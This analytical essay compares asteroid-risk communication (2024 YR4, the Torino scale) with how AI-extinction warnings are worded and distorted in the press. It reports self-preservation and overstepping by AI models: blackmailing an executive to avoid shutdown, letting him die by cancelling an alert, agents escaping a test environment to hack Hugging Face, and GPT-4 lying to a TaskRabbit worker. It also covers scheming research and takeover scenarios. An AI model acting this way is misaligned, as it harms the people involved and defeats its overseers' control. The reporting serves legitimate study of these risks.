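The same formula gives −1.96 for the first estimate of 0.05%. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), NASA's review of the episode, also reports a first value above −2, which prompted the three centres to check one another's work. The result is sensitive to the asteroid's width, which NASA estimated at 40 to 90 metres. That range alone would move the peak value from about −0.5 to +0.3.

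Even when its estimated risk was highest, 2024 YR4, the most threatening asteroid in 20 years, was probably a little less likely to hit Earth than some undiscovered asteroid of its size. Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives the highest Palermo value for Apophis as 1.10, which means that an impact was about 13 times as likely as a random one by an object of its size. Apophis's chance of hitting was slightly lower than 2024 YR4's, but objects of its size hit Earth far less often. The two asteroids were only one level apart on the Torino scale.

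Binzel would answer that the public cannot use a Palermo value without a scientist to interpret it. He compared the Torino scale to a "decoder ring" because someone has already done the interpreting.

### How the agencies and the press behaved

Governments had agreed beforehand that IAWN would issue a warning for any object at least 10 metres wide with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. IAWN issued its first warning outside an exercise on 29 January 2025. Micheli and colleagues describe how observers then shared out time on the largest telescopes because the asteroid was fading quickly. The space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect it met a week later and decided to wait until it had faded from view.

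ESA advised its partners to be open about what was known, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. NASA said little at first to avoid dramatising something that would probably go away. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* notes that the computed odds meanwhile changed in full view of the press and public.

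NASA refused to publish a map of where the asteroid might land and asked other organisations not to publish one, arguing that such a map leaves out the much larger region of space through which the asteroid would pass safely. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper redrew it to include several countries that had not been on it, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA's reason was fair, because a country on the map would have looked far more endangered than it was. But the orbital data were public, so the choice was between an official map with an explanation and an unofficial one without it.

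Reporters most often asked why the odds kept changing. One headline that Borzych lists said NASA had doubled the chance of an impact, which made the change sound like the agency's decision. A video asked whether the asteroid was "going to kill us all". Borzych judged that most coverage was accurate and called the episode generally a public relations success. He based this on interviews with 36 experts, about 900 emails and a reading of the press, so his evidence is about what journalists wrote. Nobody yet knows how well readers understood the coverage or whether the quick all-clear reduced trust in astronomers.

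After astronomers determined that Earth was safe from 2024 YR4, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose to 4.3%. The Torino scale has no level for lunar impacts, although *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* warns that debris could have threatened satellites and people working on or near the Moon. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that they found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to detect it. Using the new measurements, NASA (2026) announced in March that the asteroid would miss the Moon's surface by 21,200 km.

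Some people still chose the alarming description despite the scale. In June 2026, Artem Koshelenko reported in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that an astronomer considered 2024 YR4 the most dangerous asteroid for Earth. The article did give the chance of impact as 0.0017%, or about one in 59,000.

### What an alert scale needs

The Torino scale works as well as it does partly because astronomers know how often rocks hit Earth. According to Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux*, one the size of a car arrives about once a year and one the size of a house every few decades. Astronomers can therefore call an asteroid routine and show what they are comparing it with. New observations also settle most cases in days or weeks, before people have spent much on precautions.

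The other advantage is that few organisations announce impact odds, and they check one another. Astronomers had to work out this arrangement. In early 1999 the mathematician Andrea Milani found a one-in-a-billion chance that an asteroid would hit Earth decades later. He sent his paper to colleagues for review and then posted it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet forum accused him of a cover-up. At the Turin workshop Milani displayed a covered slide about another asteroid and asked his colleagues to agree on rules for announcing it. Under the rules they drafted, the asteroid was too small and too unlikely to hit Earth to need an announcement. The International Astronomical Union's working group later decided that astronomers should publish what they know after a few days of checking.

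The colour-coded terror alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 had none of these advantages. According to Rayl, the main complaints were that the colours did not tell people what to do or when to be concerned. Nobody outside the government could check the evidence for a change of colour, and no later observation showed whether an attack had been likely. The national level never dropped below yellow, the middle of the five colours, so people had little reason to notice it. The government abandoned the system in 2011. Binzel studied the criticisms while he was rewriting the Torino scale. He had read somewhere that the designers of the terror alerts copied his scale, though he could not document this.

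There has never been a nuclear winter, so a scale for it would have no background rate to use as the denominator in the Palermo formula. The probability of a nuclear winter would depend mostly on the chance of a large nuclear war, which is a personal probability that telescope observations can't narrow as they can for an asteroid impact. Scientists could still rate severity alone, as they do for hurricanes, by the amount of smoke that a given war might put into the stratosphere. Sagan's "Doomsday Threshold" was in effect such a scale with a single, disputed step.

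For extinction caused by AI, even the severity axis is a problem, because nobody has found a property of an AI system that determines severity the way mass and speed determine an asteroid's energy. The three asteroid centres, using the same observations, produced peak odds between 2.3% and 3.1%, whereas AI researchers disagree enormously about the odds and have no agreed calculation to check. Many of those who would announce a level also work for the companies that build the systems. A number from 0 to 10 would make their guesses look like measurements, and its colour would suggest more confidence than anyone has. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has a milder form of this problem with its Doomsday Clock, which its experts have moved towards or away from midnight since 1947 without any rule linking minutes to odds.

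People could still agree beforehand on what evidence each public statement about AI would require, as astronomers did with their 1% rule. But unlike an asteroid's rating, which doesn't affect its course, an AI rating may well change what governments and companies do, so the experts would also have to say whether the rating assumes that anyone acts on it.

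## How openly AI risk researchers state their fears

AI researchers have no equivalent of the Torino scale, so those who fear that AI could kill everyone must each decide how much of that fear to express and how to word it.

The fear is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outthink people at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains the usual argument. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line but adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also tends to give it goals, at least in the sense in which a chess program wants to win. Those goals may not be the ones its makers had in mind, just as evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and those people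 now crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals might see little use in keeping humans around. It could probably defeat them, because it would think much faster, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had foreseen. Many experts reject at least one of these steps. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

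A researcher who accepts the argument that AI might cause human extinction could tell the public so. She could instead talk about harms that people already worry about, such as lost jobs, and hope that the resulting laws also guard against extinction. Or she could mention extinction calmly, as one of several risks that careful people can manage.

### Saying it in full

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, chose to be fully candid. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024) gives three reasons for asking bluntly. First, other groups already bargain and compromise, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but give the public a "watered-down" version. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, politicians will pass drastic laws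 only if they understand that everyone will die otherwise.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London AI company Conjecture had already made the accusation about private and public views more harshly in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay from October 2023. They accused people in AI safety of hiding their wish to stop the race to superhuman AI because they thought stopping it was politically unrealistic. "Lying" fits only some of these cases. Someone who supports a mild rule and keeps quiet about wanting a stronger one is being selective, but she is lying if she says the mild rule would be enough and doesn't believe it.

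If MIRI is right about politicians, it does not face Schneider's double ethical bind, because the honest message is also the one that works. But its prediction about audiences could be wrong. MIRI accepts that people may discount it in the short term and that it has probably made some mistakes. It also planned a detailed online reference for the complexities that its popular book would leave out, which is what Schneider advised. It wanted spokespeople besides its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, whereas the nuclear winter campaign depended heavily on Sagan.

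In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares (2025), urged others to be as frank. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

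Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one really fears. This doesn't require rudeness, and he is happy for a speaker to tell a senator, "you don't have to agree with me". His examples of cowardice include saying that the risk deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Soares is complaining about people who understate a strong belief, whereas Sagan's mistake in *Parade* was to overstate a thinly supported possibility.

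Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to include rules with real force. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

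Soares thought the advance praise for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), was better evidence. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. This suggests that blunt language doesn't put off everyone in that profession. But most of the people in AI and most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Praising a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting to shut down an industry.

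### People with lower estimates

One reader who replied to Soares agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but didn't believe the book's title. The reader suggested that people with similar doubts could state what they do believe with the same confidence, for example that the danger is real and that society should do more about it. Another reader found it annoying when speakers treat a disputed claim as obvious, and recommended telling listeners which parts of the argument are harder to accept. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

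Candour from researchers with lower estimates is important because otherwise an audience hears only the higher ones. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 25% and 90%. The average is about 25% and the median is 5%. If only the two most worried researchers talk to a senator, the average estimate the senator hears is 57.5%, although both researchers have been honest.

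Soares thinks researchers who have spent years arguing over whether the chance of AI killing everybody is 25% or 90% sound hesitant to outsiders, and forget that both camps think the race to superintelligence is reckless. He is right that either estimate is reason enough to oppose the race, since hardly anyone would knowingly accept even a 25% risk. But the number still affects which remedy to choose. Someone at 25% thinks humanity will probably survive, and may worry more than someone at 90% that a badly designed ban would make things worse.

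### Is the book's title too certain?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition stated in the book. In the sentence Kraus quotes as its central claim, everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. MIRI also writes in its strategy that it wants humanity to build such systems one day, once people know how to do so safely. Taken literally, the title is a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe. A six-word title has to omit something, and this omission makes little difference to what they want governments to do now. But it is the same kind of simplification that Schneider described, and it makes the future sound bleaker than they think it has to be.

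The book is very confident even with the condition restored. Kraus thinks this confidence depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds a superintelligence. If each pessimistic answer had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction would be 73%. For extinction to have a 95% chance, the three chances would have to average more than 98%.

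Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject this way of counting. They think a superintelligence would beat humanity whatever the obstacles, much as a chess grandmaster would beat an ordinary player, who can safely predict the result but none of the moves. The analogy helps with the second question, but it does little to show whether the AI would be an opponent at all.

Kraus's strongest objection is that weaker AI systems might help researchers learn how to control stronger ones, one generation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods tested on an AI too weak to kill anyone may fail on the first one that can, just as tests on Earth may not show how a spacecraft will behave near Mars. Kraus answers that they give no clear reason to expect such a sharp break between weaker and stronger systems. Neither side can yet prove its point, so Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to be less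 certain, though this doesn't justify their critics in worrying less.

The book also tells a story in which an AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, escapes from a company that does no real safety testing. Kraus found the world's passivity in the story implausible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate models that had taken unauthorised actions against real targets during security tests. The companies did react to a warning sign, as Kraus expected, but only after their tests had failed to contain the models.

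An overconfident book title can still be honest. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, so there is little reason to think he inflates his public estimate to frighten people. He may be wrong about the danger, but he seems to be saying what he believes. The same title would be an exaggeration from someone who privately put the chance at 30%.

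### Starting with jobs and children

Other people who fear extinction think talking about it is a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should start with harms people can picture happening to them. They believe people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no experience to compare with an AI takeover. Three of the four work in campaigning or marketing, two of them for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned with AI safety.

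An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages picked at random. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of the six.

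The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but cannot show how persuasive any of them is. Six messages could all persuade many people, or all persuade hardly anyone. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a politician, and the researchers admit that three messages are a small sample of what a campaign could say about any theme.

They also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion even though no full nuclear war had ever happened. They think it did so because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, extinction by AI may become a more effective subject as people see AI systems do alarming things. They ran their test before the incidents of 2026, so its ranking may already be out of date.

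Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about nearer harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Outrage over chatbots linked to suicides, for instance, could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that it could also lead only to age limits on chatbots. In *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder new to AI safety makes a similar case for starting with concrete harms.

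Speakers who mainly fear extinction can conceal that fear by talking only about other harms, even if everything they say is true. Suppose a volcanologist fears an eruption but finds that residents care more about volcanic gas, which is damaging their crops, so she talks only about the crops. The town compensates its farmers but never marks an evacuation route, because she hasn't told residents what worries her most.

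She could avoid this by talking about the crops first and then saying, "The same gas makes me fear an eruption, and that is why I want more instruments on the mountain." Residents could still decide that they care only about the crops. Annette Baier's test for trust, whether people would still trust the speaker if they knew what she was keeping from them, also supports this approach. A parent who supports a law on chatbots may not mind learning that its sponsors also fear extinction, but might feel used on learning that they chose children as a theme because it scored well in a message test. Trippenbach and colleagues state their larger aim openly, but in a research paper that few of those parents will read.

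A speaker who presents a smaller danger before a larger one isn't necessarily being deceptive, since she may sincerely care about both. She misleads her audience when she lets them think the smaller danger explains the policy she wants. The approach can also fail politically. If Soares is right about SB 1047, lawmakers become suspicious when a remedy doesn't seem to match the danger its supporters describe.

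### The measured tone of company leaders

People who run AI companies have usually spoken about extinction more calmly than MIRI does. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. He asks people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He thinks that people making sensational claims became too prominent in 2023 and 2024, demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and so provoked a backlash.

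Amodei discusses extinction openly and does not tell others to keep quiet about it. He describes ways an AI might come to exterminate humanity, for example by imitating rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or by concluding that it is playing a video game. He calls misalignment, meaning an AI with goals its makers didn't intend, a "real risk with a measurable probability". But he denies that theory alone shows it is inevitable, or even probable, and he believes "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

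In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of Amodei's essay but objected to how it treats people who are more worried. He considers "doomerism" a slur, and thinks its label "autonomy risks" lets readers avoid the thought of an AI takeover. He blames the backlash mainly on companies and investors with money at stake. Neither he nor Amodei offers evidence that separates the effect of alarming language from the effect of lobbying. Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that industry leaders demand proof that their projects will destroy the world, when they should have to show that the projects won't.

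Amodei's caution about theory is reasonable and a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as certain. But "our odds are good" could mean a 99% chance of survival or a 75% chance, and the audience needs to know which. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. That estimate could leave humanity with nearly a 90% chance of surviving the decade, which some people would call good odds and others an emergency.

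A numerical estimate would also make Amodei's policy recommendations easier to judge. He favours limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. By the cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use, a 10% chance of extinction would already justify very expensive precautions if they worked. So someone who wants only limited rules must think the chance is much lower, or doubt that stronger rules would reduce it. Readers can't tell how much each reason counts without his estimate.

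Company leaders also have financial reasons to choose their words carefully, but critics disagree about whether those reasons lead them to understate or exaggerate the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), Marx argues that predictions of disaster bring AI companies press coverage and impress investors. Alarm could attract money but also invite regulation, so an executive's tone is weak evidence of what they believe. Statements that embarrass the speaker's employer are better evidence. For example, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

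The calm tone may not last. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had said days earlier that AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase.

### What is known about the effects

The most direct test of a candid warning was a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times, and their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public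 Event*).

That 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. When people choose from wide bands, a few who cross a boundary can move the median by a whole band.

The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend a lecture on human extinction are not typical of the public. Before the lecture, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey. Some may also have raised their answers afterward because they felt they were expected to. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, though the survey was anonymous.

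Of the 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's confidence rose the most. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but the pattern suggests that a candid talk most easily persuades the people least able to check it. That gives the speaker more reason to mention objections. Kestin mentioned several, and nobody knows how far the newcomers' estimates would have risen if he hadn't.

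Critics of extinction talk also fear that it distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Reading a few headlines is very different from years of campaigning, but the result gives researchers little reason to hide one danger to protect interest in another.

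Campaigners have begun to pay popular video makers. *Superintelligent AI*, by the British nonprofit ControlAI, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects to make such material. Nobody has reported whether viewers changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

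Emphasizing a more frightening true detail can draw a larger audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the paper, but people who saw only the title did not learn how artificial the situation was.

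Frightening language could also encourage violence. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and an OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and MIRI asks for action by governments, not individuals. Still, anyone who tells millions of people that a company may kill their children should say clearly which responses they reject.

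The presenter of a paid video may not share the sponsor's fear. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode with ControlAI's money, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously and has interviewed people on several sides. The philosopher Stephen John would say that a spokesperson's private doubts don't matter if a reliable institution stands behind the claim. Here the institution is a campaign group that few viewers know, and many of them watch because they trust Green. The episode could have told viewers who paid for it and how worried ControlAI and Green each are.

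## How warnings of AI extinction are simplified on their way to the public

A researcher can decide how much of her fear to express, but she controls only the first version of her warning. Reporters then shorten it, editors write a headline, and strangers share the headline. Warnings about AI have lost caveats at each of these stages, and researchers have sometimes left caveats out themselves.

### The blackmail test

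In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models would harm the organisations using them. In the best-known version, a model had access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model found messages showing that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down.

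Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so 79 or 80% of the time. Anthropic's researchers disclosed that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real workplaces usually offer other ways out. In a more extreme scenario, which the researchers called "extremely contrived", most models let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. This scenario is presumably the source of the word "murder" in the title of Drew Spartz's video.

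Nolan reported these limits in the article, but the headline gives only the rate and the threat to the models' "goals or existence". Someone who read only the headline could think that 96% of AI systems would blackmail anyone who tried to replace them. The figure came from one scenario, which Anthropic had written so that the model could either accept its replacement or use the affair for blackmail.

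Some of the dramatic language came from Anthropic's own researchers, who wrote that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". VentureBeat reported that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions". Both phrases attribute intent to the models, which is harder to establish than that they wrote a blackmail message.

### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that much of the research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that people did not intend, has this fault. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. But researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would happen by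 chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, including a 16-sign "sentence" that was little more than a request for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar anecdotes about AI. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. A *New York Times* article on how AI could destroy humanity repeated the story. People who retell it rarely mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't use the web.

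Summerfield and colleagues also think that frightening cover stories make ordinary results look sinister. An assistant told to recommend one dessert may waver after learning that another is better, and nobody would worry. They consider this formally equivalent to many tests in which a model wavers between finishing a task and letting someone shut it down. They also object that the blackmail test closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but is little evidence of how often they would do so at work.

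A defender of such tests could reply that a worst-case test has to be extreme, just as engineers crash cars into walls without suggesting that most journeys end that way. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this and answered that researchers must still find out whether a behaviour recurs and under what conditions. They granted that AI, unlike apes, improves quickly, so waiting for every control might delay a study until it was out of date. But they rejected the argument that the stakes justify a lower standard of evidence for scheming. They seem right about the evidence, but too strict if they mean that precautions must meet the same standard. High stakes justify precautions, as with the volcano, but they don't justify a higher estimate of how likely the harm is.

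The charge of contrivance fits the blackmail study better than the charge of relying on anecdotes, since Anthropic reported rates for many models. Anthropic's later work partly supports the charge of contrivance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Anthropic had trained Claude 4 for safety almost entirely on conversations, which did not prepare it to act through software tools. They think the model treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI character would do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude.

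This resembles Summerfield and colleagues' example of an actor who can play a gangster without being one. But an actor with a loaded gun is dangerous even if he thinks he is in a play. Similarly, a model that thinks a real company is fictional could send a real threat, so the explanation makes the result less sinister but not harmless.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment by training a model on Anthropic's written principles and on stories about admirable AIs. Low rates can mislead as much as high ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after Anthropic trained it on scenes similar to the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. A headline announcing that Claude had stopped blackmailing people would have been accurate about the test but wrong about the larger problem. The Next Web's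 headline also stated as fact that the model learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, although the researchers had written only that it "most likely" did.

The argument continued after *Lessons from a Chimp*. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that laboratory tests lack realism but still finds the behaviour concerning, and proposes monitoring real incidents. Soon afterwards, in a prominent incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Nobody had scripted that break-in, so the objection to contrived plots doesn't apply to it, but it was a different kind of misbehaviour from the blackmail. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, thinks such agents are pursuing the tasks people gave them by routes nobody expected. One of his readers replied that this isn't reassuring, quoting a finding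 that the agents knew the hacking was out of bounds and seldom let ethical hesitation limit them.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, developers slow down and humans keep control, and in the other, the AI kills everyone.

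The title of *AI 2027* makes it sound like a prediction for that year. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the AI it describes to arrive, but the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving were later. In the months after publication, Kokotajlo changed his date to an even later one.

The difference between the most likely year and a middle estimate is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, leaving 30% for later or never. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, though her middle estimate is 2028 and she sees a 65% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027. If it hasn't, many people will count her forecast as a failure, even though she thought this more likely than not.

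Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. One example is the chain of events that Sagan feared would lead from Kuwait's oil fires to famine in Asia. Scenarios are still worth writing because they can help people notice problems they would otherwise miss. But readers need to know whether a scenario is meant as an illustration or a forecast, and a title with a year in it suggests a forecast.

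### What Coxon wrote

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people making AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He was reporting what other people believe could happen, and he gave no probability. Two Anthropic researchers then backed him in posts that VandeHei and Allen quote alongside his, and the three statements are easy to confuse.

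| Speaker | Whose belief | Outcome | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | People building AI | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science | His own | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Above 10% |
| Samuel Marks, a safety research lead | AI developers | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly within a few years | None given |

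Retellings merged the three statements. VandeHei and Allen summarised them all as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", though Hubinger had allowed ten years. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, instead lengthened Coxon's timeline. The headline quotes a period that Coxon had not used and that is more than double the time he had mentioned. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presents the belief as Coxon's own claim. That is probably fair to his opinions, but it omits what his colleagues thought, the part of the post he was best placed to know about.

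The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, whose title presents Hubinger's warning as a threat. Hubinger had estimated a risk and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Estimating a danger isn't the same as threatening to cause it, though one may reasonably think it wrong to keep building something under those conditions.

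Other outlets softened the warning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, a phrase that would also cover a one-in-a-billion chance. PBS wrote that *some* people working on AI believed it could *threaten* human life. "Some" may be more accurate than Coxon's wording, since he cannot know what everyone in the industry believes.

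Important qualifications spread less widely than the posts. NDTV quoted Hubinger as also saying that he thought the risk from present models was low and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

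These remarks are hard to reconcile with the post's flat statement that neither company "is acting responsibly", unless Coxon thinks that joining the race is itself irresponsible, as he probably does. But someone who read only the post might think he had witnessed misconduct. The post had already left out the distinction between misconduct and joining the race before any journalist reported the warning.

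### Why this warning spread

According to Forlini, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which complained that safety had taken a back seat to products, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million in 48 hours. PBS reported that Coxon's posts had reached over 100 million people, but one person can account for many views.

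Coxon was less senior than several of those who had warned before him. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument. By September 2026, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and politicians in both parties were ready to criticise the industry. Forlini points to worries about jobs and to the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. In his reply, Hubinger, a senior employee, also gave the story a number and put his name to it.

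Lichtenberg also applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade. People judge how plausible a claim is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When one person expresses it, others find it a little more plausible and repeat it, which makes it even easier to recall. Some may also repeat it because disagreeing has become awkward. The claim gains believers without new evidence.

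Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance that a volcano is about to erupt, and then ten neighbours tell her that it is. She thinks someone who has examined the evidence is 1.5 times as likely to give this warning if the danger is real as if it is not. If all ten examined the evidence separately, their warnings multiply the odds by about 58, and she should now be 87% confident. If nine are repeating the first, she has one piece of evidence and should be 14% confident. She may not be able to tell from the conversations which is the case.

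Most of the people who shared Coxon's post resemble the nine. Hubinger and Marks had evidence of their own, including access to models the public had not seen, but they worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than a repost but weaker than two independent investigations. Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The size of the audience is thus not evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

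### Three objections to the doom story

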